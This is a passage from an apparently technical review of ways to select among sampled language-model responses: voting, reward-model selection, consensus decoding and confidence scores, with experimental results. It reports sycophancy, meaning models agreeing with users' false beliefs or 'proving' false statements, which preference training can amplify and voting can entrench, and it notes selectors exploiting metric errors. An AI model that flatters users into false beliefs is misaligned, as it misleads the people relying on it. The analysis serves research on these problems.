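Voting does worse on questions that are too hard for the policy. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples from two older 7- to 8-billion-parameter models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy rose a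 great deal on a minority of questions. The largest loss on any question was 47 points, consistent with the limit of 50.

Bahuguna found that agreement among samples was a poor guide to whether the vote was right, so voting only when the samples agree is an unreliable remedy. On the questions with the highest agreement, the vote was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, the latter barely above the 25% expected from guessing. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) reports similar trouble with small models and argues that drawing fewer samples cannot repair a vote whose modal answer is wrong. Drawing fewer samples does not change the modal answer, but it can still raise average accuracy. In the two-difficulty example, accuracy on the hard questions is 0.41 with five votes and almost zero with a thousand.

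### Combining a vote with a reward model

A vote cannot recover a correct answer that is less common than a wrong one, and best-of-n can select a rare answer whose reward is mistakenly high. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods so that each limits the other's weakness. It groups the samples by final answer, discards every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold α, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward.

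The filter works because it removes rare answers, which can have the largest reward errors even when the reward model's average error is small. If ε² is the mean squared error of the rewards on the policy's samples, an answer with probability p contributes p times its squared error to ε², so its error is at most ε/√p. If ε is 0.01, an answer that the policy gives once in 10,000 samples can have an error of 1, the whole range of the reward, while an answer that it gives once in 100 samples can have an error of at most 0.1.

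The theory measures how far the selected answer falls short of the best one. With a single best answer, the probability ratio C is simply one divided by the probability of that answer. Ignoring constants and logarithms, once n is somewhat larger than C, the shortfall of the combined method is at most

ε* + √(Cε²),

where ε* is the reward model's error on the correct answer itself. Di and colleagues prove that no selector can improve on the order of this bound in the worst case. With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, the second term is about 0.04, the same as for the best possible method in the earlier analysis of best-of-n. Unlike the guarantee for best-of-n, this one does not weaken as n grows.

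Adding samples does not guarantee that majority voting will perform well. If several wrong answers are each more common than the correct one, voting's shortfall relative to the best answer stays large even with many samples. Weighting the votes by a perfect reward model's scores does not always help, because enough votes for a mediocre answer can outweigh a few for the best one.

The guarantee for the combined method rests on strong assumptions, including that each prompt has exactly one best answer and that the reward model's average error is small on the policy's own samples. The proof also sets the threshold α to 3/(4C), which requires knowing roughly how often the policy gives the correct answer. If α is too high, the method discards the correct answer, and if α is zero, the method is the same as best-of-n. These conditions suit math problems better than advice or essays.

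Di and colleagues drew 500 samples per question on MATH-500 from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and scored them with AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model trained for mathematics. Best-of-n reached 83.6% accuracy and voting 86.4%. Combining the two gave between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the threshold, which ranges from two fewer correct answers than voting alone to five more. On AIME 2024, voting accuracy stayed low as n rose from 100 to 2,000, while best-of-n accuracy tended to decline. The combination beat both from 200 samples on, and its accuracy did not fall noticeably.

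The best-of-n baseline may be weaker than usual because it ranked each answer by the average score of its responses. In ordinary best-of-n, a common answer has many chances to produce the top-scoring response, and averaging removes that advantage. The combined method also reintroduces some of the sensitivity to style that voting avoids. When several answers pass the filter, the choice between them depends on a reward model that scores whole responses, and it can give a higher score to a common wrong answer whose explanations are longer or more polished.

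## Consensus among samples from a model biased by preference training

Majority voting selects a response without using a reward model, but developers have usually already trained the policy against one through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If that training makes the policy agree with users more often, more of the samples will agree with the user, and voting does not correct for this.

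### How preference training raises agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and separate the responses that agree with it from those that correct it. They prove that training toward the ideal policy described earlier, which reweights a response with score r by exp(r/β), changes the probability of agreement by

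Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)],

where A is one for an agreeing response and zero otherwise, and both the covariance and the average are over the original policy's responses. Agreement becomes more common exactly when exp(r/β) is higher on average among agreeing responses than among correcting ones.

Equivalently, training multiplies the odds of agreement by the ratio of those two averages. A ratio of 2.85 would raise a 30% agreement rate to 55%, but a 1% rate only to just under 3%, so the effect is small when the original policy almost never gives in to the user.

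When training is weak (large β), the policy stays close to where it started, and agreement rises if agreeing responses have the higher average score. Stronger training gives more weight to the very highest scores, which can reverse this effect. For example, if every agreeing response scores 1, while 99% of correcting responses score 0 and the other 1% score 10, agreement rises at β = 10 but falls at β = 2. Best-of-n behaves similarly. It changes the probability of agreement by n times the covariance between A and uⁿ⁻¹, where u is a response's score percentile.

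The reward model may favor agreement because the people who compared the responses did. Shapira and colleagues measure this bias on pairs with one agreeing and one correcting response, by averaging the log-odds that labelers prefer the agreeing one. If the reward model can fit the labelers' preferences exactly, agreeing responses score higher on average if and only if the average log-odds is positive. It can be negative even when labelers choose the agreeing response most of the time. For example, if they chose it 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs and 1% of the time in the rest, they would choose it 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds would be slightly negative and correcting responses would score higher on average. When the reward model cannot fit the preferences exactly, the theorem requires the bias to exceed a margin that grows with the model's error.

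Labelers might favor agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, but they did not test this. Hiring more labelers would not remove a bias they share, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*.

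### How often reward models favor agreement

To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions on which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt they generated 128 responses, instructing the model to agree with the user in half and correct them in the other half. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

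Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, with similar figures for all three reward models. On most prompts, the reward models scored corrections higher, so light training against them should make the policy less sycophantic there. The instructions may have made the agreeing responses more encouraging in tone. The experiment did not control for tone or length, so part of the gap may reflect style.

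They then split the prompts by whether agreeing or correcting responses had scored higher, and ran best-of-n on a different policy. As n grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and fell on the others. Both the split and the selection used the same reward model, so the theory largely guarantees this pattern if the two policies write similar responses. The experiment does show that the gap carried over to a policy that was not instructed to agree or correct.

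In the comparison most relevant to voting, which involved no selection, a Llama 3 model trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model agreed with users' false beliefs more often than it had before that training. Any selector applied to the trained model therefore starts with samples that have the higher rate of agreement.

### Voting when the user states a false belief

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the user has suggested the wrong one. The table gives the probability that a majority vote returns the user's answer.

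| Share of samples giving the user's answer | 1 vote | 5 votes | 21 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| 45% | 45% | 41% | 32% | 16% |
| 55% | 55% | 59% | 68% | 84% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 97% | over 99.9% |

If preference training raises the share of sycophantic samples from 30% to 55%, majority voting goes from removing nearly all the sycophancy to increasing it. A single sample is then wrong 55% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 samples is wrong about 84% of the time. The share also depends on how hard the user pushes. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), all three models tested agreed with a wrong opinion more often when the user expressed it over several rounds than when the user expressed it once.

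With more than two options, the user's answer can win the vote with 40% of the samples if no other answer has as many. Voting has an advantage on open-ended questions because wrong answers usually differ from one another. A user's stated belief may weaken that advantage by giving the mistaken samples a common answer.

Whether voting reduces sycophancy depends on how sycophantic answers are spread across prompts, which the average rate does not show. If 30% of samples on every prompt give the user's answer, a vote over many samples almost eliminates it. If 60% of samples give it on half the prompts and none do on the others, the average is still 30%, but a vote over many samples raises the rate toward 50%.

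In some settings the average rate of sycophancy is so high that most samples must be sycophantic on some problems. *BrokenMath* (2025) tested whether models would "prove" subtly false versions of competition problems. GPT-5 did so in 29% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 70%. An average of 70% is possible only if false proofs make up most of the samples on at least 40% of the problems. On proof problems, GPT-5 accepted the false statement in 21.5% of cases when it could solve the original problem and in 47.7% when it could not. A sycophantic majority is therefore more likely on questions that are hard for the policy.

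Two experiments have measured voting under this kind of pressure, both with few samples. In *MONICA*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted wrong answers as cues in prompts for reasoning models and took a vote among five samples. The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, for each kind of cue.

| Source of the wrong answer | Without voting | Vote of five |
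|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 38.1% | 42.0% |
| Leaked metadata | 41.6% | 35.5% |
| Unauthorized access | 31.2% | 34.1% |
| Validation function | 46.3% | 44.5% |

Voting only slightly reduced the influence of a user's suggestion. On average across three models, the vote still returned the suggested answer on 38% of MMLU questions and 42% of questions from the science test GPQA, but on only 5% of questions from the AIME math competition.

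Zhou, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery in Motion*, measured how often models that answer questions about videos abandoned a correct answer under seven kinds of misleading prompt. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average rate was 44.9% without voting and 44.7% with a vote among three samples. With voting, the rate fell from 60.5% to 55.2% when the user rejected the correct answer, but rose from 30.6% to 36.8% when the user endorsed a wrong one.

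Zhou and colleagues conclude that the errors are systematic and do not come from random sampling. *SPINE* (2026) supports this by varying temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At all four temperatures tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave way within 25 turns of sustained pressure in 91 to 93% of conversations.

However, votes this small could not have shown a large effect. With two possible answers, a vote of three changes the probability of either answer by at most 9.6 percentage points, and a vote of five by at most about 15. The changes in both directions match the theory, but the figure of 84% for 101 votes was calculated, and neither experiment tested it.

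### Changing the samples

Developers could avoid voting on prompts where the majority is sycophantic, but those prompts may be hard to identify. In Bahuguna's tests on science questions, agreement among the samples was a poor guide to where voting lowers accuracy, and token-level entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, also failed to identify those questions. The prompts contained no user opinions, but there is no obvious reason the signals would work better when the samples agree because the user suggested an answer.

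Polling several models helps only if their errors differ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges. By the usual formula for correlated votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation, ten such judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate models, including those from different companies. The experiment tested how models judge, not how they answer users, but models trained on similar preferences could easily share a tendency to agree with users.

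Changing how often the policy agrees is more direct. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops training from increasing agreement with a false belief. It subtracts a penalty of β·log(M₁/M₀) from the score of every agreeing response, where M₁ and M₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) for agreeing and correcting responses. If M₁ is no larger than M₀, there is no penalty. In the earlier example, the correction would bring agreement back down from 55% to 30%, and a vote would again remove most of what remains. They have not tested the correction in training. It needs a detector that recognizes agreement with a false belief, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

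Zhou and colleagues estimated the direction in an already trained model's internal activations that separates sycophantic from neutral prompts, and subtracted it while the model generated its answer. This lowered the average rate of abandoned answers from 44.9% to 19.5%, a far larger improvement than the vote achieved. The method requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models do not have.

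### Consensus in free text

For free text, minimum Bayes risk decoding replaces the vote count with a measure of similarity. From n samples y₁, …, yₙ it returns the one with the highest average similarity to the whole set,

(1/n) Σⱼ s(yᵢ, yⱼ),

where s(yᵢ, yⱼ) is the similarity of response i to response j. The method treats every sample as a possible correct answer and picks the response that would be closest to it on average. If s is one when two final answers match and zero otherwise, the method is majority voting. As n grows, the average approaches the expected similarity between response i and a random response from the policy. A response therefore scores well if it resembles what the policy usually writes, in every respect that affects s.

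Those respects can include length, tone and formatting. In a variation on the rice example, 45% of samples advise eating the rice, all in the same cheerful style. The other 55% advise discarding it, with 20% blunt, 20% technical and 15% apologetic. Suppose two responses score 0.6 in similarity for giving the same advice, plus 0.4 for sharing a style. A cheerful response then has an average similarity to the samples of 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.45, while a blunt or technical one has 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.41. A vote on the advice alone would favor discarding the rice, but similarity-based consensus selects a response that advises eating it, because the wrong responses are more alike in style.

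The effect on length is milder. If similarity falls with the squared difference in length, consensus favors the policy's average length. Unlike a length-biased reward model, it doesn't favor ever longer responses, but it also doesn't correct a policy that preference training has made wordy. These effects follow from the formula, and their size in practice depends on how sensitive the similarity measure is to style.

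### Exploiting the similarity metric

Many similarity measures are learned models with errors that selection can exploit. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) studied this in machine translation, where developers use neural networks to score a translation against a reference. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag sampled 128 translations of each passage from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and used each of a range of metrics to select one. On every metric that compares translations with references, the translations selected with that metric had the best average score. Selecting with MetricX, a learned metric, produced a MetricX error score of 0.66, compared with 1.58 for greedy decoding.

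Human raters did not see a matching improvement. When they marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs, selection with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. Some of the selected translations were significantly worse, even where other learned metrics scored them higher, so checking the result with a different metric is not a reliable safeguard.

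In one example, a Chinese seller says that an order has not shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and another learned metric, XCOMET-XXL, both selected a fluent translation in which the seller does not have the item in stock. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that such errors arise partly because a metric such as MetricX compares a translation only with the other samples and ignores the source text. If many samples contain the same fluent mistake, each raises the others' scores.

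Earlier studies found that people preferred translations chosen this way. Kovacs and colleagues think those gains may have come from better fluency and style, which have less room to improve now that language models write fluently. In their own study, selecting with a single metric reduced accuracy for most language pairs.

Their remedy is to combine metrics. Each metric ranks the 128 samples, and the selector returns the one with the best average rank. The most successful mix combined learned metrics with simpler ones that count overlapping words or characters. Human raters found it significantly better than greedy decoding overall, and it was the best method for five of the six language pairs. The table shows error scores for two of the pairs by type of text, where lower is better.

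| Text | Greedy decoding | Consensus by MetricX | Consensus by mixed metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, news | 1.95 | 3.47 | 2.16 |
| English to German, user reviews | 3.66 | 3.30 | 2.81 |
| English to German, social media | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| English to German, speech | 3.59 | 3.37 | 2.88 |
| Chinese to English, news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Chinese to English, user reviews | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.06 |
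| Chinese to English, manuals | 1.70 | 2.60 | 1.58 |

The mix of metrics beat greedy decoding on every type of text except news, though many of the differences are small and only one rater judged each translation. As with ensembles of reward models, mixing reduces only the errors that the metrics do not share. In the seller example, the wrong translation scored low on two other metrics, and the combined ranking avoided it.

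The mix also included quality-estimation metrics, which score a translation against the source text without comparing it to the other samples. These metrics function as reward models, so the selection was not purely by consensus, and part of the improvement may have come from reintroducing a reward model.

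## Selecting by likelihood and self-certainty

Likelihood and self-certainty score each response separately, whereas consensus methods compare responses with one another. Both scores are calculated from the next-token probabilities that the policy computed while generating the response. They need no second model, similarity metric or extractable answer, so they also work for programs and essays.

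### Four scores from the same probabilities

Let a response consist of the tokens y₁, …, yₙ, drawn from a vocabulary of V tokens. At position i, the policy gives each token v in the vocabulary a probability pᵢ(v), which depends on the prompt and the preceding tokens.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Total log-probability | Σᵢ log pᵢ(yᵢ) |
| Average log-probability | (1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ(yᵢ) |
| Negative entropy | (1/n) Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log pᵢ(v) |
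| Self-certainty | −(1/(nV)) Σᵢ Σᵥ log(V·pᵢ(v)) |

The sum of the token log-probabilities is the logarithm of the probability of the whole response. Many papers report perplexity, which is exp(−average token log-probability), so the response with the lowest perplexity has the highest average log-probability.

Entropy and self-certainty both use the full distribution at each position, but entropy weights each token by its probability, while self-certainty weights all tokens equally. The many tokens with tiny probabilities therefore dominate self-certainty. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. One distribution gives them 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, and another gives them 50%, 49.98%, 0.01% and 0.01%. Negative entropy is higher for the first (−0.17 against −0.70), because the second is split between two tokens. Self-certainty is higher for the second (3.6 against 2.1), because it gives the other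 two tokens almost no probability. A policy can therefore have high self-certainty while its probability is split between a few good continuations.

### Length and normalization

A 20-token response with an average log-probability of −0.3 has a total of −6. A 200-token response with an average of −0.1 has a total of −20. Selecting by total log-probability favors the short response, which is over a million times as probable, while selecting by the average favors the long one. Some developers compromise by dividing the total by n^α, where n is the number of tokens. In this example, any α below about 0.52 selects the short response and any larger α selects the long one, so the choice of α sets a preference for length.

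Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LBR*, observed both biases in recommender systems where a language model generates product titles. The systems recommended too many products with short titles when scoring by total log-likelihood, and too many with long titles when dividing that total by length. Long titles contain more easily predicted tokens because few products in the catalog share the same opening words. To correct for this, they replaced the token count with a measure of how many choices the catalog leaves open at each token. Free text has no catalog, so this correction can't be applied to it directly.

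Splitting a likelihood score into parts does not by itself remove the penalty on long reasoning. *PiCSAR* (2025) adds the log-probability of the reasoning to the log-probability of the final answer given that reasoning. By the chain rule, the sum is the log-probability of both together, so without normalization, long reasoning still lowers the score.

In 2019, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne searched exhaustively for the translation of each sentence that a machine translation model rated most probable. For more than half of the sentences, that translation was the empty string. Ari Holtzman and colleagues described a different failure in 2020. When they searched for highly probable continuations of a text, the language model GPT-2 produced loops, and each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable.

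Repetition raises the average log-probability per token because the copies are easy to predict. Suppose a ten-token sentence averages −2 per token the first time and −0.05 in every later copy. The average rises to about −0.25 with ten copies and −0.10 with forty. The total falls from −20 to −24.5 and then −39.5, so ranking by total penalizes the extra copies, though it can still favor a loop among texts of equal length. Both experiments searched for the most probable text. A selector chooses only among sampled responses, so the risk of picking a loop grows with the number of samples.

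### Step length

A response's average log-probability also depends on the length of its reasoning steps. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, studied this average as a way to choose training examples. Four models wrote five responses each to 800 math problems, and a fifth model, Qwen3-4B-Base, scored them. The highest-scoring responses had longer reasoning steps. Almost all the responses were correct, so the preference for longer steps had little to do with correctness.

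The first token of a step usually has a low probability because the reasoning could continue in many directions. In Wang and colleagues' examples, an opening "Wait" or "But" has a log-probability between −5.5 and −6.7. An 8-token step has an average log-probability of −2.15, while a 67-token step averages −0.41 because its many predictable tokens offset the first one.

The selected responses were shorter overall, at about 9,800 tokens against 15,400 for the others, even though average log-probability tended to rise with total length. One of the four models wrote in longer steps and scored well above the rest, which outweighed the effect of total length. Responses from a single policy probably differ less in step length, so the bias may be smaller in best-of-n. The experiment did not include self-certainty.

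Leaving the first token of each step out of the average made the selected responses much more useful for training. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 77.8% on MATH-500 after training on them, compared with 59.4% after training on responses selected by the plain average.

### Self-certainty with up to 64 samples

Kang and colleagues compared self-certainty with other confidence scores by drawing 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and selecting among the first 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. On LiveBench-Math, a set of questions released after the model, only self-certainty kept improving in accuracy up to 64 samples. The other scores, including entropy and perplexity, leveled off or declined after 16.

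Perplexity also favored responses that never reached an answer. On fairly hard questions from the MATH set, many of these responses repeated themselves, stopped early or rambled without following the instructions. Self-certainty gave them low scores. The accuracy comparisons excluded responses without an extractable answer, so they do not reflect this weakness of perplexity.

The table shows percent accuracy on the MATH test set for several ways of using self-certainty and for two baselines, majority voting and taking the first response that contained an answer.

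| Rule | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| First response with an answer | 49.08 | 49.09 |
| Response with the highest self-certainty | 54.63 | 56.70 |
| Majority vote | 58.60 | 63.40 |
| Answer with the highest total self-certainty | 59.06 | 63.51 |
| Rank-weighted vote, p = 1.2 | 58.86 | 64.10 |
| Answer with the highest average self-certainty | 46.92 | 32.94 |

Selecting the response with the highest self-certainty clearly beat taking the first answer, but the majority vote was more accurate and gained more from extra samples. The order was the same for a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. With 64 samples on easier MATH questions, its accuracy was 84.08% using self-certainty and 87.62% using the vote. Self-certainty is more useful where a vote is impossible, as in programming tasks, where nearly every sample is a different program. On those tasks, it beat greedy decoding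 with both models tested.

### How one overconfident sample can win

The last row of the table shows overoptimization without a reward model. The rule averages the self-certainty of all responses that share an answer and returns the answer with the highest average. With 64 samples, it was 16 percentage points less accurate than taking the first answer.

Averaging removes errors from the scores of common answers but not from those of rare ones. In a made-up example, self-certainty is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its mean is 17.5 for correct responses and 17.2 for incorrect ones. Five-eighths of the responses are correct, and every incorrect response gives a different answer. The table shows the expected values.

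| Samples | Average of the correct answer | Highest wrong answer | Highest correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.5 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| 64 | 17.5 | 18.2 | 18.6 |

With 64 samples, the average for the correct answer covers 40 responses, so unusually high and low scores cancel out. The 24 wrong answers have only one response each, and the one that scores highest by chance is selected. As n grows, the winning average rises while accuracy falls, even though correct responses score higher on average and form a majority. Selecting the single highest-scoring response still works here, because the correct answer is then also judged by its highest score. Di and colleagues' filter, which discards rare answers before comparing scores, would remove the wrong answers that score high by chance.

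### Votes weighted by confidence

Confidence-weighted voting gives answer a the total

Σᵢ cᵢ·1(aᵢ = a),

where cᵢ is the confidence score of response i and aᵢ is its answer. Common answers keep their advantage, but the weights may be too similar to matter. In an example that Kang and colleagues print, a correct response has a self-certainty of 17.81 and an incorrect one 17.13. In a vote, the correct response then counts for only 4% more, which explains why totals of self-certainty gave almost the same accuracy as an ordinary vote.

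Kang and colleagues therefore weight by rank. Among N responses, the one with the r-th highest self-certainty gets

(N − r + 1)^p

votes. Setting p to zero gives majority voting, and a very large p returns the answer of the most confident response. Ranks also limit the damage from one extreme score. With 64 responses and p = 1.2, the most confident response has 3.4% of the votes, compared with 1.6% in an equal vote, no matter how far its score lies above the others.

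The gain over majority voting on MATH was 0.7 percentage points at 64 samples. Kang and colleagues compared values of p on the test questions, so part of this gain may be luck. At p = 2, accuracy fell to 60.02%, well below that of majority voting.

As with votes weighted by a reward model, a vote weighted by perfect scores can still select a wrong answer. In an example from *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), four wrong responses that agree outvote a correct response that has twice the weight of each wrong one.

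### Scoring parts of a response

An average over thousands of tokens can hide a brief breakdown in the reasoning. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced DeepConf to look for such breakdowns. It measures confidence at each position by

−(1/k) Σⱼ log pᵢ⁽ʲ⁾,

where pᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the j-th highest probability at position i and the sum covers the k most probable tokens. This is close to self-certainty, but it ignores the rest of the vocabulary. DeepConf averages the values over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens. It then scores the response by its lowest window, by the mean of its lowest 10% of windows, or by its final 2,048 tokens, which Fu and colleagues call the tail.

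They drew 512 responses per question and compared a plain vote with two alternatives. One weighted all the votes by average confidence. The other kept only the 10% of responses with the highest tail confidence and took a weighted vote among them. The table shows percent accuracy on math competitions.

| Model and test | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Top 10% by tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
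| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

The weights alone again made little difference, but discarding responses had a large effect, sometimes helping and sometimes hurting. Each test has only 30 problems, so even the gain of 14 percentage points comes from about four problems. Fu and colleagues attribute losses like the one in the last row to the model's overconfidence in wrong answers. Keeping 90% of the responses avoided that loss but gave up most of the gains.

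DeepConf can also stop a response early when its confidence drops below a threshold. With the stricter threshold, this cut generated tokens by 44% to 85%, although part of the reduction came from ending the sampling once the votes agreed. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) simulated early stopping with a small reasoning model and found no advantage over drawing fewer samples. At half the full compute, drawing fewer samples gave 90.0% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 88.4% for the best stopping rule.

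### Whether length can change the score

Padding a response with filler can raise its self-certainty, although Kang and colleagues concluded from their plot of self-certainty against length that longer, emptier reasoning cannot. Self-certainty is an average over tokens, so it rises when the filler's average is higher than the reasoning's. If 400 tokens of reasoning average 17 and 400 tokens of filler average 19, the padded response scores 18.

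*U-Space* (2026) tested this directly by adding filler to the reasoning while keeping the question and answer fixed. Self-certainty and DeepConf's score both moved toward their values on the filler. Padding can therefore raise or lower either score, depending on whether the filler is more or less predictable than the original reasoning. The plot by Kang and colleagues also combined responses to different questions, which can hide a relation between length and score among responses to the same question.

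When models haven't been rewarded for confidence, the bias may be toward shorter responses. Mallappa sampled 16 responses to each of 500 math problems from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and used AUROC to measure how well several scores separated correct from incorrect responses to the same problem. AUROC is the probability that a random correct response scores higher than a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance.

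| Score | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shorter response ranked higher | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Length alone did at least as well as DeepConf's score, and the score added no detectable information beyond length. Confidence in the lowest window tends to be lower in a long response because there are more windows. When Mallappa followed individual MATH-500 responses from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest window's confidence fell by 0.74 on average. When the tokens were shuffled, which breaks up the slow drifts in confidence, it fell by only 0.15.

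Mean confidence, which is close to self-certainty, also stopped predicting correctness once Mallappa removed the effect of length. On GSM8K, its correlation with length was −0.50. A selector of this kind favors short responses, which helps when they are more often right but could fail on questions that need long ones. The model was small, and only 31 of the MATH-500 problems had both right and wrong answers, so the result does not rule out the larger gains that Fu and colleagues found with stronger models.

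### Telling right from wrong on the same question

A score can look informative because it identifies easy questions. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten responses to each. All responses to the first question score one and nine are right, while all responses to the second score zero and one is right. The AUROC over all twenty responses is 0.9, but the score is useless for choosing among the responses to either question. Response length shows the same pattern. Althoubi reports that it predicts correctness on MATH-500 with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 across eight models, largely because hard questions lead to long responses.

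Zhou and colleagues tested five reasoning models on competition math and graduate-level science. When they compared responses to the same question, self-certainty had an average AUROC of 0.615, compared with 0.532 for negative entropy and 0.528 for the log-probability of the most likely token. This supports using self-certainty over the older scores, but its advantage over chance was small, and for GPT-OSS-20B it was only 0.029. When they compared questions instead of responses, self-certainty ranked the easier question higher 73% of the time. Kang and colleagues' plot shows a clear separation between correct and incorrect responses, but it combines many questions, so the separation partly reflects difficulty.

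A model can even be more confident in its wrong responses than in its correct ones. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) tested five models on four sets of math and science problems. Self-certainty had a within-question AUROC below 0.5 in 8 of the 20 combinations, including all four for Ministral3-14B, where it ranged from 0.32 to 0.41. Given a correct and an incorrect response from that model to the same question, choosing the more confident one would usually mean choosing the incorrect one. DeepConf's tail score had a higher AUROC than self-certainty in 18 of the 20 combinations, but it was also below 0.5 for Ministral.

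Zhou and colleagues also got slightly higher accuracy by basing weights on the end of the response, where the model settles on an answer. With 256 samples per question, majority voting averaged 78.71% accuracy. Rank weights based on the whole response raised this to 79.45%, and weights based on the last 500 tokens raised it to 79.71%, though GPT-OSS-20B did not benefit from either.

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) reports more favorable results for confidence scores. Their mean correlations with accuracy range from 0.219 to 0.605, with self-certainty the highest. However, these correlations are across groups of responses with similar scores, and grouping averages out much of the noise that a selector faces when choosing a single response.

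Iwase and colleagues instead propose cutting each response off three-quarters of the way through, having the model write a new ending, and checking whether it reaches the same answer. Correct answers recurred more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations, and in most of them this test separated right from wrong better than the confidence scores did. It works without token probabilities, but each new ending uses extra tokens.

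### Style, fluency and preference training

Confidence scores also depend on a text's form. In all five models that Zhou and colleagues tested, tokens for formatting, punctuation, mathematical symbols and digits had higher average certainty than ordinary words. When a word was split into several tokens, the later tokens also scored higher than the first, but leaving them out did not reliably improve the score. A response with more headings or equations could therefore gain certainty without being more accurate, although the experiment did not measure how often this changes which response is selected.

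Kang and colleagues suggest that self-certainty detects mistakes because an early error lowers the model's confidence in later steps. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested how much the order of the steps matters. They drew ten responses per question from each of three models, shuffled the sentences within each response, and used the confidence scores of the shuffled text to select a response. Average accuracy across five tests changed by at most about two percentage points for any model, though the paper's exact figures conflict. No score could have made much difference on questions where nearly all ten responses were right or nearly all were wrong. Even so, the result suggests that these scores depend more on whether each sentence reads smoothly than on whether one step follows from another.

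When preference training has shaped the policy, likelihood also brings back the preferences of the reward model. For the ideal trained policy described earlier, the log-probability of response y is

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β − log Z,

where π₀ is the original policy, r is the reward, β is the weight of the penalty, and Z is the same for every response to the prompt. Selecting by total log-probability therefore adds r/β to each response's original log-probability. A reward advantage of 10β is enough to offset a hundred extra tokens at −0.1 each.

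Suppose the reward model gave a higher score to the response that tells the user to eat the rice. Training makes the policy more likely to write that response, and selecting by likelihood then favors it again. Averaging over tokens weakens this effect for long responses but does not remove it. Self-certainty is not related to the reward in such a simple way. Kang and colleagues tested it on math and programming, and those tests do not show how it behaves when a user states a false belief.

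## Selecting by P(True) and stated confidence after preference training

Unlike likelihood and self-certainty, P(True) and stated confidence come from a follow-up question about whether the finished response is correct. The answer may reveal errors that the token probabilities did not, but the model giving it has usually been through preference training.

### Asking for confidence

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) by giving a model the question again with one sampled answer and asking whether that answer is true or false. The table shows an adapted version of their prompt and two ways of asking for a stated confidence.

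| Method | Text after the question and answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | "Is this answer (A) true or (B) false? It is:" | Probability that the model continues with "(A)" |
| Percentage | "How confident are you in this answer, from 0% to 100%?" | The number the model writes |
| Phrase | "How confident are you in this answer? Choose from 'very low' to 'very high'." | The phrase, converted to a number |

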